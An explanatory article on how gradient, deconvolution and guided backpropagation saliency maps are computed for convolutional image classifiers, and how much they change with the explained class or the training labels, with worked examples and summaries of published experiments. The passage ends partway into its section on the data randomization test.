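# Sensitivity to labels and readability in backpropagation-based saliency maps

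## What is a backpropagation-based saliency map, and how are the three basic versions computed?

A saliency map is an array the size of a neural network's input that gives each pixel a score for its role in the network's output. It is usually displayed as an image in which higher scores are brighter, and is meant to show which parts of a photograph mattered when the network classified it. Saliency maps are also commonly called sensitivity maps or pixel attribution maps.

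A trained image classifier uses millions of multiplications to turn a photograph into scores for perhaps a thousand classes, and people want saliency maps because those scores don't show why "gazelle" came out ahead of "goat". A saliency map is a post-hoc explanation, meaning that it is computed after training and doesn't change the network. In their survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) classify most explanation methods as post-hoc and warn that such explanations may not reflect the real basis for a prediction.

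Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, made maps by sliding a grey square across test images and recording how far the probability of the correct class dropped at each position. These maps are easy to interpret, but each position of the square requires another run of the network. A backpropagation-based map takes one forward pass and one backward pass, however many pixels the image has. The three covered here, all published between November 2013 and December 2014, are the gradient map, deconvolution and guided backpropagation. The gradient map tends to look like scattered noise. Deconvolution and guided backpropagation give much clearer pictures, but these depend very little on the class being explained.

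### The network and its backward pass

A classifier receives a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels as 150,528 numbers, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters, each a grid of weights, over this array. At each position, the layer multiplies each filter's weights by the numbers underneath and adds up the products. The sums for one filter form a "feature map". In VGG-16, which many of the later experiments used, the filters are 3 by 3 pixels, so a unit in the first layer responds only to a tiny patch of the image.

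The ReLU (rectified linear unit) follows the convolution and replaces every negative number with zero, so its output for an input y is max(y, 0). A unit is active if y is positive. Some layers then apply max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. Near the end, fully connected layers combine the remaining values into one raw score per class, called the logit. Finally, the softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1.

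Backpropagation applies the chain rule of calculus backward from the output. During training, it computes how the error would change with each weight. For a saliency map, the weights stay fixed and the calculation continues back to the pixels. A signal starts at one logit and crosses the layers in reverse. At a convolution, it passes through the same filters, flipped. At a max-pooling layer, it goes only to the position that held the maximum. At a ReLU, the true derivative lets the signal through only if the unit was active. The three basic maps handle convolution and pooling the same way and differ only at the ReLU.

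### The gradient map

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, set out to rank the pixels of a given image by their influence on the score of a given class. They began with a case where the answer is plain. If the logit S were a linear function of the image x, say S = w·x + b, then the size of each weight in w would measure the importance of its pixel. A deep network is far from linear, but in the close neighbourhood of one particular image a linear function approximates it:

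S(x) ≈ w·x + b, where w = ∂S/∂x at that image.

This w is the gradient map. Each entry is the rate at which the logit would change if one pixel value increased very slightly while the others stayed fixed.

Simonyan and colleagues also used the map to locate objects. They sampled the object's colours from pixels above the map's 95% quantile and the background's colours from pixels below its 30% quantile, then used a segmentation algorithm to outline the object from these samples. In the localisation contest of the 2013 ImageNet challenge, the method had an error of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner. But they had trained their network only on labels for whole images, with no boxes or outlines, so the gradient evidently carries some information about where an object is.

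Saliency maps are computed from the class's logit rather than its probability. Simonyan and colleagues gave the reason when describing a related technique, which searches for an artificial image that maximizes a class score. They noted that a class's probability can also rise because the scores of other classes fall. The same reasoning applies to saliency maps. By the chain rule, the gradient of the probability of class c equals that probability times the difference between the gradient of c's logit and the probability-weighted average of the gradients of all the logits. A map of the probability would therefore reflect the logits of every class, not just c's.

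### Deconvolution

A month earlier, Zeiler and Fergus had built deconvolution for a different purpose. They wanted to see which image patterns excite a given feature map deep inside a network, and to use the resulting pictures to find faults in the network's design. The method runs the network forward on an image, sets all but one activation in the chosen layer to zero, and works back toward the pixels by repeating three operations. Unpooling puts each value back where the maximum had been, using positions recorded during the forward run in what Zeiler and Fergus call "switches". Rectification sets negative values to zero. Filtering applies the network's own filters, flipped vertically and horizontally.

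Zeiler and Fergus added the rectification because feature maps are never negative after a ReLU, and they reasoned that a reconstruction of a feature map should not be negative either. In their pictures of the 2012 ImageNet network, they saw that the first-layer filters had little coverage of middle frequencies and that the second layer had aliasing. They shrank the first filters from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7 and moved them in steps of two pixels instead of four, which improved classification.

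Zeiler and Fergus typically used deconvolution to examine a single strong activation in a convolutional layer, on an image they had picked because it excited that feature map, so the method did not need to tell one class from another. Later work used it to explain class logits, which requires a distinction between classes that it was not designed to make.

Although the description sounds unlike a derivative, Simonyan and colleagues showed that it very nearly is one. Filtering with the flipped kernel is exactly how a derivative crosses a convolution, and the switches send a signal exactly where the derivative of max-pooling would send it. Only the ReLU step departs from the gradient. (Some networks of the time also had layers that normalise local contrast, which deconvolution simply passes over. In 2016 Mahendran and Vedaldi, in *Salient deconvolutional networks*, tested this difference too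 and found that it has little effect.)

### Guided backpropagation

In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) mainly investigated whether classifiers need max-pooling. They replaced the pooling layers with ordinary convolutions that move in larger steps, and lost no accuracy on several benchmarks. The resulting network had no switches. Without them, deconvolution gave recognisable patterns for the lowest three layers but no sharp image structure for higher layers. They attributed this to higher layers responding to many variants of a thing, which leaves no single picture to reconstruct unless the method uses a particular input image.

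Guided backpropagation applies both masks at once. A signal passes back through a ReLU only if the unit was active in the forward pass, as in the gradient method, and the signal itself is positive, as in deconvolution. The pattern of active units depends on the input image, so it partly replaces the missing pooling switches. Requiring positive signals blocks the negative ones, which belong to units that would lower the activation being studied.

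To compare the methods on equal terms, Springenberg and colleagues added 2 by 2 max-pooling to the trained network, which provided switches. Guided backpropagation worked equally well with and without switches, while deconvolution failed completely without them. Because this network had been trained without pooling, they also tried a standard network trained with it, and guided backpropagation gave cleaner pictures there too. They judged this by eye, using images of what activates a unit, and did not test whether the picture changes when one explains a different class.

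### The three rules side by side

Take one ReLU. Let y be the unit's input in the forward run, and R the signal that arrives from above in the backward pass. The signal that goes on downward is:

- for the gradient map, R if y is positive, and otherwise 0;
- for deconvolution, R if R is positive, and otherwise 0;
- for guided backpropagation, R if y and R are both positive, and otherwise 0.

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, state the rules in this form and call the condition on y the "forward ReLU" and the condition on R the "backward ReLU". Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016), in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, describe the same contrast by where the information comes from. The gradient uses information from the layers below, which processed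 the image, while deconvolution uses information from the layers above, which carry the signal from the chosen unit.

A network with two inputs is enough to show the difference. Suppose the image has two pixels, with values 2 and 1. Three hidden units have the filters (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 1), and the logit is the sum of their outputs weighted by 2, −1 and 1. The inputs to the hidden units are 2, 1 and −2 + 1 = −1. The ReLU turns the −1 into 0, so the logit is 2·2 − 1·1 + 1·0 = 3. In the backward pass, the signal that reaches each hidden unit is its logit weight.

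| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Resulting map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | |
| Input y | 2 | 1 | −1 | |
| Signal R from above | 2 | −1 | 1 | |
| Passed on, gradient | 2 | −1 | 0 | (2, −1) |
| Passed on, deconvolution | 2 | 0 | 1 | (1, 1) |
| Passed on, guided backpropagation | 2 | 0 | 0 | (2, 0) |

Each map is the sum of the filters, weighted by the values the ReLU passes back. For deconvolution, the map is 2·(1, 0) + 1·(−1, 1) = (1, 1).

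We can check which map gives the correct rates of change by adjusting a pixel slightly. Raising the second pixel from 1 to 1.1 lowers the logit from 3 to 2.9, a slope of −1, which matches the gradient map. Deconvolution gives that pixel +1, which has the wrong sign, because it passes the signal back through unit 3, which was inactive on this image. Guided backpropagation gives it 0 because the pixel's only effect is to lower the logit, and the rule removes such effects.

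Guided backpropagation thus differs from the gradient only where an active unit receives a negative signal, and from deconvolution only where an inactive unit receives a positive one. It is easy to pick an example that hides this. Molnar's textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* illustrates the gradient and deconvolution with four units whose inputs are 1, 0, −1 and −10 and whose signals are 0.4, 1.1, −0.5 and −0.1. The gradient rule passes on 0.4 and three zeros, and deconvolution passes on 0.4, 1.1 and two zeros. Guided backpropagation, which the chapter does not work out, would match the gradient here, since the one active unit happens to have a positive signal. (The chapter also describes deconvolution as remembering which activations the forward run set to zero. Its formula and its numbers contradict this: at a ReLU, deconvolution ignores the forward run altogether.)

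For the gradient map, R at every layer is the true derivative of the logit with respect to the unit's output. For the two modified rules, this holds only at the topmost ReLU layer, because R at lower layers already reflects all the deletions above. Springenberg and colleagues acknowledged this by calling the results of both rules an "imputed" version of the gradient. Mahendran and Vedaldi built eight reversed networks by combining four treatments of the ReLU with two of max-pooling, and wrote that only the one that computes the gradient has an immediate interpretation.

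The gradient at a pixel is a sum over all the routes from the pixel to the logit that run through active units. Each route contributes the product of the weights along it, so two negative weights on one route make a positive contribution. In guided backpropagation, a pixel stands out only if some route links it to the output entirely through active units and positive derivatives, as *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) explains for a variant of the method. Even then, negative contributions that meet the route along the way can cancel it. A guided map therefore contains many more zeros than a gradient map.

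The clear maps look simpler than the gradient map, but computing them is no simpler. All three methods need a forward run and one backward pass through the same layers. Any deep-learning software computes the gradient by default, while the other two methods require the user to override the ReLU's derivative. Guided backpropagation uses two conditions where the gradient uses one.

Without the ReLUs, all three methods would give the same map, because they differ only in how they pass the signal back through ReLUs. In the example, the logit would become a linear function of the two pixels with the slope 2·(1, 0) − 1·(0, 1) + 1·(−1, 1) = (1, 0), and each method would return (1, 0). Nie and colleagues concluded that the usual justification for gradient maps, that a network is roughly linear around one image, cannot explain why deconvolution and guided backpropagation look so different from the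 gradient. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) instead calls guided backpropagation undefined for a linear model. The difference is one of wording, since both papers agree that a linear model has no ReLUs for the rule to act on.

### Two meanings of "label"

Writers say that a map is or is not "sensitive to labels", and they mean two separate things by it.

A saliency map explains one chosen class. A network with a thousand classes has a thousand logits, and the backward pass can start from any of them, including those for classes that are not in the picture. Class sensitivity is how much the map changes when the class is switched while the image, the weights and the pattern of active units stay the same. Suppose the small network above has a second logit, with the weights −1, 2 and 1. Switching from the first logit to the second changes the gradient map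 from (2, −1) to (−1, 2), the deconvolution map from (1, 1) to (−1, 3), and the guided backpropagation map from (2, 0) to (0, 2). So all three rules can respond to the class in a network with three hidden units. Experiments on large networks found that two of them hardly do so there, which is not obvious from the rules alone.

The other meaning concerns the labels that the network learned from. To measure this sensitivity, one trains the same architecture twice on the same images, once with the correct labels and once with randomly shuffled labels, and then explains the same test images with both networks. The map's training-label sensitivity is how much it changes between the two networks. Adebayo and colleagues introduced this procedure, called the data randomization test, and trained on the shuffled labels until the network had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better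 than chance on new images. Its weights and pattern of active units differ from those of the properly trained network at every layer, so the computations behind the two maps differ far more than they would after only switching the class being explained.

A map could pass one of these tests and fail the other. Deconvolution or guided backpropagation might give different pictures for differently trained networks, because their filters leave different traces of the image, but still give the same picture for every class within each network. The term "label sensitivity" is therefore safe only when a statement holds for both tests.

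### Readability and faithfulness

Readability is how easily a person can see recognisable structure in a map, and its opposite is visual complexity. Faithfulness is how correctly a map shows what the network's output depends on. A map can have either property without the other. An edge detector, a classical tool that marks sharp transitions in an image, produces very readable pictures without using any network, and Adebayo and colleagues found these pictures strikingly similar to some saliency maps. A speckled map is hard to read but may be faithful. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) tried to remove the speckle in *SmoothGrad*, but they conceded that pixels scattered seemingly at random across an image might really be central to the network's decision.

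Early papers often did not distinguish the two notions. Grün and colleagues, for example, compared the maps that several methods produce for VGG-16 and took the sharpness of guided backpropagation as a sign of progress. They also compared the guided maps of four networks and remarked that networks with lower error rates show more sharply focused features. This remark assumes that the sharpness of a map comes from the network rather than from the method or the photograph.

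Faithfulness also depends on the question a map is meant to answer. The gradient map of the small network is exactly right for tiny changes but not for large ones. Based on the slope of 2, setting the first pixel to 0 should lower the logit by 4, but the logit drops by only 3 because unit 3 becomes active along the way and adds 1. Showing the effect of a slight change therefore takes a different map from showing what would happen if the object were absent. For a real network, there is also no list of correct pixel scores to check a map against, which is why so much of the evidence is indirect and comes from comparing maps with each other.

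### How researchers measure whether two maps are alike

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similarly two maps order the pixels. It is the ordinary correlation between the two maps' pixel ranks, with each pixel ranked by its score within its own map. It is 1 if the orders are the same, −1 if they are reversed and about 0 if they are unrelated. Changing a map's brightness or contrast does not affect it.

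Rank correlation depends heavily on whether the scores keep their signs. If four pixels have the scores 4, −3, 2 and −1 in one map and −4, 3, −2 and 1 in another, the rank correlation between the maps is −1. Taking absolute values changes it to +1. Adebayo and colleagues therefore report the measure both with and without absolute values. For some methods the two versions lead to opposite conclusions about the same pair of maps, so a rank correlation means little unless the reader knows which version was used.

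SSIM, the structural similarity index, comes from research on image quality and should track what a viewer would notice. It compares two images a and b through small windows at matching positions. In each window it takes the means μ, the variances σ² and the covariance σ(a,b), and computes

SSIM = (2·μa·μb + c1)(2·σ(a,b) + c2) / ((μa² + μb² + c1)(σa² + σb² + c2)),

where c1 and c2 are small constants that prevent division by zero. The average over all windows is the score for the pair. Identical images score 1.

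To find out what counts as a low score, Adebayo and colleagues compared the gradient maps of 50 ImageNet photographs with random noise. The average scores were 0.00027 for SSIM, −0.00049 for rank correlation with signs and 0.00032 for rank correlation without signs. Unrelated noise therefore scores about zero, but zero may not be the right baseline for two maps of the same photograph, which can share its outlines even if they have nothing else in common. Shared empty areas also raise SSIM, which matters for guided backpropagation. In a window where both maps are zero throughout, the formula reduces to c1·c2 / (c1·c2) = 1, a perfect match, so two maps with large empty areas in the same places can score high even if they differ elsewhere. Rank correlation has a related weakness, because all the zeros in a map tie for the same rank.

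### What the display does to the map

A raw saliency map is a list of positive and negative numbers, three per pixel for a colour image. To display the map, someone has to choose how to convert these numbers into brightness. Smilkov and colleagues compared the options on the Inception v3 network and found that the choice can have a large effect on the impression the picture makes.

To reduce the three colour values at each pixel to one, Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute value. A pixel with +3 for red and −3 for green thus appears as strong as one with +3 for both, whereas adding the channels would have cancelled the +3 and −3. They also averaged the maps of ten cropped and mirrored versions of each image, so the pictures that introduced the gradient map to most readers were already somewhat smoothed.

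Whether to keep the gradient's sign depends on the data. In MNIST, where handwritten digits are always white on black, a positive gradient means that brightening that pixel would raise the class score. In photographs, the sign depends on the surroundings. Smilkov and colleagues give the example of a white ball on a dark background, which yields positive gradients, and a dark ball on a bright background, which yields negative ones, though the network may recognise both equally well. They found absolute values clearer for ImageNet photographs. However, absolute values hide whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the class score. A diverging colour scale keeps this information by showing positive scores in one colour and negative scores in another.

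The values are then scaled to brightness levels for display. A few pixels usually have much larger gradients than the rest, and if the largest gradient sets the scale, the map may look almost entirely black. Smilkov and colleagues cap the values at the 99th percentile, which gives the top 500 or so pixels in a 224 by 224 image the same brightness and makes the rest brighter. When Mahendran and Vedaldi renormalised the intensities of maps from a network with random weights, the maps covered the whole region of the image that could affect the chosen unit and lost some of their apparent focus.

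Some methods also multiply the map by the image. In a linear model, weight times pixel value is the pixel's contribution to the score. The same holds for the small network, which has no constant terms. Its gradient (2, −1) times the input (2, 1) is (4, −1), and the two numbers add up to the logit, 3. But an edge in the photograph can appear in the product even if the map has none. And if black has the value 0, the product is always 0 on a black ball, however much the network's output depends on those pixels.

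The three maps of the small network show how much rests on these decisions. Each cell gives the brightness of the two pixels.

| Display | Gradient (2, −1) | Deconvolution (1, 1) | Guided backpropagation (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute values, largest set to 1 | 1, 0.5 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Signs kept, largest magnitude set to 1 | 1, −0.5 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Signs kept, lowest set to 0 and highest to 1 | 1, 0 | undefined | 1, 0 |
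| Times the input, largest magnitude set to 1 | 1, −0.25 | 1, 0.5 | 1, 0 |

In the third row, the gradient and guided backpropagation maps become identical. The second pixel, which lowers the logit, is as black as a pixel with no influence. In the first row, it is half as bright as the pixel that raises the logit, but nothing indicates that its effect is in the opposite direction.

Rescaling matters most when comparing maps for two classes. If the map for "cat" were a tenth of the map for "dog" at every pixel, the cat logit would be a tenth as responsive to the image, but the two maps would look identical after each was rescaled separately. To compare classes, Smilkov and colleagues scaled both maps to the range from 0 to 1, subtracted one from the other and coloured the difference from blue through grey to red. Grey means that the two maps agree in relative brightness, though they may still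 differ in strength by any factor.

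## Does the map change when a different class is explained?

Researchers who have tested several convolutional networks agree that deconvolution and guided backpropagation give nearly the same map whichever class is explained. Most of them found that the gradient map changes a great deal from class to class, but in an early experiment it looked almost as fixed as the other two.

### Choosing a different neuron

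Mahendran and Vedaldi tested this on AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest. They pointed out that a backward pass depends on the signal at the top, which selects the neuron to explain, and on information from the forward pass about which units were active and which positions held the maximum at each pooling layer. They called the latter "bottleneck information", kept it fixed at its values for a photograph of a house, and changed only the signal at the top. They started from the most active neuron in a layer, then a random neuron that still gave a non-empty picture, and then a random positive mixture of all the layer's neurons. The pictures barely differed, especially when the backward pass started at the last layer, where each neuron stands for a class.

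This held for deconvolution, the gradient, and a hybrid that treats the ReLU exactly as guided backpropagation does. Mahendran and Vedaldi concluded that the gradient and the hybrid highlight whatever foreground object the network has detected, and that selecting a different class neuron does not make them highlight a different object.

They also gave the map for the highest-scoring class to a segmentation algorithm, which used it to outline the object. They tested this on 4,276 images from 445 categories, only 215 of which were among the classes the network knew. With AlexNet, the outlines from the gradient overlapped the true ones by 57.1% on average (shared area divided by combined area), and those from the hybrid by 55.6%. Deconvolution scored 48.3%, little better than the 46.3% for a fixed blob in the middle of the image. Gradient maps can therefore find an object even when the network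 has no class for it, so when a map highlights the right object, the class it was computed for may have little to do with it.

### Measuring the distance between two maps

Nie and colleagues came to a different conclusion about the gradient. For a photograph of a tabby cat, they computed maps from VGG-16's highest logit and from several randomly chosen ones. The gradient map changed greatly from one logit to the next, while the deconvolution and guided backpropagation maps stayed almost the same. For each of 10,000 ImageNet images, they then measured the Euclidean distance between the maps for two random logits. The average distance was much larger for the gradient than for the other two methods. In the trained network, it was slightly larger for deconvolution than for guided backpropagation.

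Nie and colleagues found the same large gap between the gradient maps of two logits in a VGG-16 with random weights, even though the logits of an untrained network have no meaning. If two maps have length 1 and the angle between them is θ, their distance is √(2 − 2·cos θ), which is 0 for identical maps and about 1.41 for unrelated ones. Two unrelated speckle patterns are therefore far apart even if neither contains any information about a class. A large distance shows that the map responds to the choice of logit, but not that it marks the pixels that matter for that class. A distance near zero is more conclusive, because a map that stays the same cannot be used to tell two classes apart.

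The same consideration may partly explain why the two groups disagree about the gradient. Two speckled maps can cover the same region at the same density but differ at nearly every pixel, so a viewer will find the object in the same place in both even though the pixel-by-pixel distance is large. This can't be the whole explanation, since Nie and colleagues also saw the change by eye. The groups also used different networks and photographs, and either difference could matter.

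In another experiment, Nie and colleagues made a barely visible change to a photograph of a panda that caused VGG-16 to classify it as "busby", a tall fur hat. They used the fast gradient sign method, which changes each pixel's value slightly in the direction that increases the network's error. The gradient map of the altered image was very different from that of the original, but the deconvolution and guided backpropagation maps barely changed.

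This is strong evidence about the two modified methods but weaker evidence about the gradient, because the alteration changed both the class being explained and, as Nie and colleagues note, the pattern of active units inside the network. The gradient map might have changed just as much after an equally small alteration that left the answer at "panda". Only a comparison with such an alteration could show how much of the change is due to the class.

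Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, tested a much wider range of methods. For each of 200 validation images, they computed one map for the correct class and one for a random class, and compared the two with SSIM. The methods fell into two groups, one scoring very close to 1 and the other between 0.4 and 0.8.

The group near 1 consists of methods that replace the gradient with another backward rule:

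- deconvolution and guided backpropagation;
- RectGrad, a relative of guided backpropagation that deletes all but the largest signals;
- the usual versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the class score among the units of each layer in turn until it reaches the pixels;
- Deep Taylor Decomposition and Excitation Backprop, which divide the score by a rule that counts only positive contributions;
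- PatternAttribution, which adjusts the weights using an estimate of what is signal and what is noise in each layer's input.

Most methods in the other group use the true gradient. Some, such as SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, average it over several versions of the image. The group also includes a version of LRP that equals the gradient times the input in ordinary ReLU networks. Sixt and colleagues found that DeepLIFT, which passes back differences from a reference image, was the only method with a modified rule that avoided the problem.

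Even for the methods that respond to the class, the maps for different classes have much in common, with scores between 0.4 and 0.8. These methods are still clearly distinct from the other group, whose maps are practically identical across classes, but their own maps differ only somewhat.

In one example, Sixt and colleagues used a photograph that shows both a cat and a dog. They applied the version of LRP that counts only positive contributions to VGG-16, explaining first "Persian cat" and then "King Charles spaniel". They scaled both maps to the range from 0 to 1 and subtracted one from the other. The L1 norm of the result, which is based on absolute differences, was 0.000371. The maps were so similar that a viewer shown one of them could not tell which animal it was meant to explain.

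### Why images with one object hid the problem

Sixt and colleagues suggest two reasons why researchers used some of these methods for years before the problem became widely known. First, there is no list of correct pixel scores, so when a map looks odd, it is easy to blame the network. Second, the standard datasets (MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet) have a single class of object per image. If the only object is a cat, a method that always marks the most prominent object gives a sensible map for "cat", and hardly anyone asks for the map for "dog".

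The weakness is visible in images with several kinds of object. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) introduced a test called the pointing game in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*. The test takes the map for a class that is present in the image and counts a hit if the map's highest point falls on an object of that class. They tested the GoogLeNet network on the PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs and also reported scores for a difficult subset, in which objects of the chosen class cover less than a quarter of the image and at least one other class is present.

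| Method | All images | Difficult images |
|---|---|---|
| Always the image centre | 69.5% | 42.6% |
| Deconvolution | 74.3% | 49.4% |
| Gradient | 79.3% | 61.4% |

Always choosing the centre gets more than two thirds of all images right, which leaves little room for a good method to do better. The gradient's lead over deconvolution grows from 5 percentage points on all images to 12 on the difficult ones. The difficult images are hard partly because their objects are small, so the whole increase can't be attributed to confusion between classes.

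A method that ignores the class can still score well on a test of how well maps distinguish between classes. Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, computed maps for the correct class of 50,000 ImageNet images, covered a patch of 9 by 9 pixels around each map's highest point with the dataset's average colours, and measured how far the activation for that class fell. On VGG-16, the average drop was 0.448 for guided backpropagation, 0.376 for the gradient and 0.081 for a random position. Gu and colleagues meant this to test how well a map distinguishes between classes, but they didn't compute a map for a second class. Guided backpropagation could therefore have come first simply by finding the most important spot on the main object.

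The weakness may matter little for some uses. Sixt and colleagues mention maps that mark signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. The disease affects the whole brain, and small local features are enough to predict it, so a scan contains no competing object that a map could highlight instead of the right one.

### Comparing the most and least likely classes

When two classes are picked at random, often neither has anything to do with the image. In *There and Back Again*, Rebuffi and colleagues (2020) instead compared the maps for the network's highest-scoring and lowest-scoring classes, which for one image were "Cardigan Welsh corgi" and "black widow spider". They computed Spearman's rank correlation between the two maps for 1,000 ImageNet images, one per class, using VGG-16. The lowest-scoring class is not in the image, so they expected its map to be uninformative and took a correlation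 near zero as the ideal.

With guided backpropagation and Excitation Backprop, maps for different classes had correlations close to 1. Stopping the backward pass at an intermediate layer and making the map there did not help, as the correlations were close to 1 at every layer. When Rebuffi and colleagues summed the gradient over channels with its signs kept, the correlation was negative, so pixels that raised the corgi score tended to lower the spider score. They attributed this to the network having learned opposite relationships between the two classes.

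Zero correlation is a debatable target. If the same ears count for "corgi" and against "black widow spider", a correct signed map should reverse when the class is switched, so a negative correlation would show sensitivity rather than a fault. Taking absolute values would hide this reversal. The choice of classes also makes the test easy, since a method might give different maps for a corgi and a spider but the same map for two breeds of dog.

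Rebuffi and colleagues also tested where networks hold information about classes by training a linear classifier on the activations of each of several layers. They used VGG-16 and ResNet-50, a 50-layer network with connections that skip layers. The classifiers were more accurate on deeper layers, so the layers near the input are less class-sensitive. The experiment measured activations, not saliency maps, but its result implies a limit on any method that gets its spatial detail from early activations.

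Grad-CAM averages the gradient over all positions in a layer and uses the averages as weights to sum the layer's feature maps. Every position therefore gets the same weights, so the result can't separate dogs from cats if the feature maps respond to both alike. Rebuffi and colleagues found that Grad-CAM gave meaningful maps only at the last convolutional layer. At most other layers of ResNet-50, it did worse in the pointing game than always choosing the centre of the image. Methods that let the gradient vary by position can still show differences between classes at earlier layers.

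They proposed a general remedy called meta-saliency, in which the network takes one small training step towards the class being explained before the map is computed. This brought the correlations closer to zero for nearly all methods. However, the map then describes a network with slightly different weights from the one whose decision needed explaining.

### Subtracting one class's map from another's

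If the maps for two classes are nearly the same, an obvious remedy is to subtract one from the other. Zhang and colleagues did this for Excitation Backprop. For a class such as "elephant", they constructed an artificial opposite, "non-elephant", by reversing the signs of all the weights that lead into the elephant logit. They then subtracted the non-elephant map from the elephant map and kept only the positive values. In an image of an elephant and a zebra, the original elephant map also marked the zebra, while the resulting contrastive map marked the elephant much more clearly.

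In the small network with two pixels, the first logit has the weights 2, −1 and 1, so its opposite has −2, 1 and −1. Deconvolution gives (1, 1) for the logit and (0, 1) for the opposite. Zhang and colleagues scaled each deconvolution map so that its absolute values add up to 1, then subtracted the opposite's map from the logit's, which here gives (0.5, 0.5) − (0, 1) = (0.5, −0.5). Removing the negative value leaves only the first pixel, which is the one that raises the logit, so the subtraction has corrected deconvolution's mistake about the second pixel.

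The subtraction is useless for gradient maps shown as absolute values. Reversing the weights turns (2, −1) into (−2, 1), but the absolute values are (2, 1) in both cases, so the difference is zero everywhere.

On the difficult PASCAL images with GoogLeNet, the contrast raised the pointing accuracy of Excitation Backprop from 60.4% to 72.3%, and that of deconvolution from 49.4% to 67.7%. With the contrast, deconvolution was more accurate than the plain gradient, which scored 61.4%. The backward pass had evidently preserved information about the class, but a much stronger pattern common to all classes had obscured it.

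The contrast made Excitation Backprop worse at a different task, using the maps to draw a box around the main object in ImageNet images. Zhang and colleagues found an error rate of 38.7% without the contrast and 57.0% with it. A contrastive map usually covers only the part of the object that best distinguishes the class, such as an elephant's head.

Gu and colleagues applied the idea to LRP. They had found that LRP maps on AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet were almost identical for the three most likely classes, and even for a random mixture of ten classes from the top hundred. Their contrastive map is

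R_contrastive = max(0, R − R_opposite),

where R is the LRP map of the class. They built the opposite either by reversing the weights, as Zhang and colleagues had done, or by spreading the class's score evenly over all the other classes. Both versions separated zebras from elephants in images where the plain LRP maps showed both animals for either class. In the test with the covered patch, the gain over plain LRP was clear on AlexNet (a drop of about 0.21 instead of 0.16) but small on VGG-16 (0.38 to 0.39 instead of 0.37). Gu and colleagues also concede that similar classes still get similar maps.

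Sixt and colleagues object that subtraction doesn't fix the underlying problem, because the backward rule still produces nearly the same map for every class and the contrast only removes the shared part at the end. Suppose two maps have the values (0.500, 0.300, 0.200) and (0.499, 0.301, 0.200). Their difference is (0.001, −0.001, 0), which becomes (1, 0, 0) after the negative value is removed and the result is rescaled for display. The final picture highlights only the first position, although the original maps differ there by just 0.001. For contrastive Excitation Backprop, they add that the subtraction acts only at the final layer, so the maps would become insensitive to the class again in a network with more fully connected layers.

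Contrastive maps still have some value despite this objection, because the pointing scores show that the small remainder can locate the right object. However, the objection means that the maps' success depends on the network's architecture.

### Vision transformers and language models

These measurements all come from convolutional networks with ReLUs. Many newer image classifiers are vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and use "attention" weights to determine how much information each patch takes from the others. Vision transformers generally use smoother functions than the ReLU, so the rules of deconvolution and guided backpropagation do not carry over directly. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) tested 13 explanation methods on eight networks, most of them transformers, and found that the methods' rankings on convolutional networks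 do not reliably hold for transformers. They did not test deconvolution or guided backpropagation, and class sensitivity was not one of the five qualities they measured.

One popular method for transformers ignores the class by design. Attention rollout combines the attention weights A of successive layers by the rule

R_L = ½(A_L + I)·R_(L−1),

where R_L is the combined result after layer L and I is the identity matrix, which accounts for information that skips the attention step. No logit appears in the formula, so the map is the same for every class. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) nevertheless uses it on bird photographs, on the grounds that each contains only one labelled object, and adds a second method that brings in the gradient of the chosen logit to make the maps class-specific. A single object per image is thus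 still a reason for accepting maps that ignore the class, though here the limitation is stated openly.

Other recent work uses tests that would expose such maps. *DAVE* (2026) compares a new method for vision transformers with six others, partly with the grid pointing game. In its usual form, this test joins images of different classes into a grid and measures the share of each class's map that falls in the correct cell. With four images, a method that is completely insensitive to the class, and so gives the same map for all four, must average exactly 25%, because that map's shares across the four cells add up to 100%.

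Researchers who study language models often explain the difference between two logits, such as those of two possible next words. For the plain gradient, this is the same as subtracting one logit's map from the other's, since the derivative of a difference is the difference of the derivatives. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) describes a method of this kind for language models and also tries it on a vision transformer, with an image of a dog and a cat. The logits were 8.14 for "basenji" and 7.59 for "Siamese cat", and the method divided the difference among 196 patches. Keeping the top 2% of the patches, about four, and replacing the rest with neutral ones was enough to make "basenji" the network's first choice. The method had been optimised for this result on this image, so the example shows that it can be used on images but does not measure how its maps change from class to class.

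## Does the map change when the network is trained on different labels?

If a network learns from shuffled labels instead of correct ones, its gradient maps change substantially. Its guided backpropagation maps change too, but they still mark the object in a plausible-looking way. Maps that multiply the gradient by the image keep the object's shape whatever the network has learned. Most of this evidence comes from small networks that classify handwritten digits. Adebayo and colleagues, who devised the test, did not include deconvolution.

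### The data randomization test

Adebayo and colleagues computed maps of the same test images from two networks of the same architecture, one trained on the correct labels and one that had memorised shuffled labels. They compared each image's two maps by eye and by rank correlation.

Shuffling the labels breaks the link between image and label without changing the images or the size of each class. With ten equally common classes, about one image in ten keeps its correct label by chance. No general rule about shapes can predict the other labels, so the network trained on shuffled labels can only get them right by memorising individual images. Earlier work on generalisation had shown that networks can do this easily.

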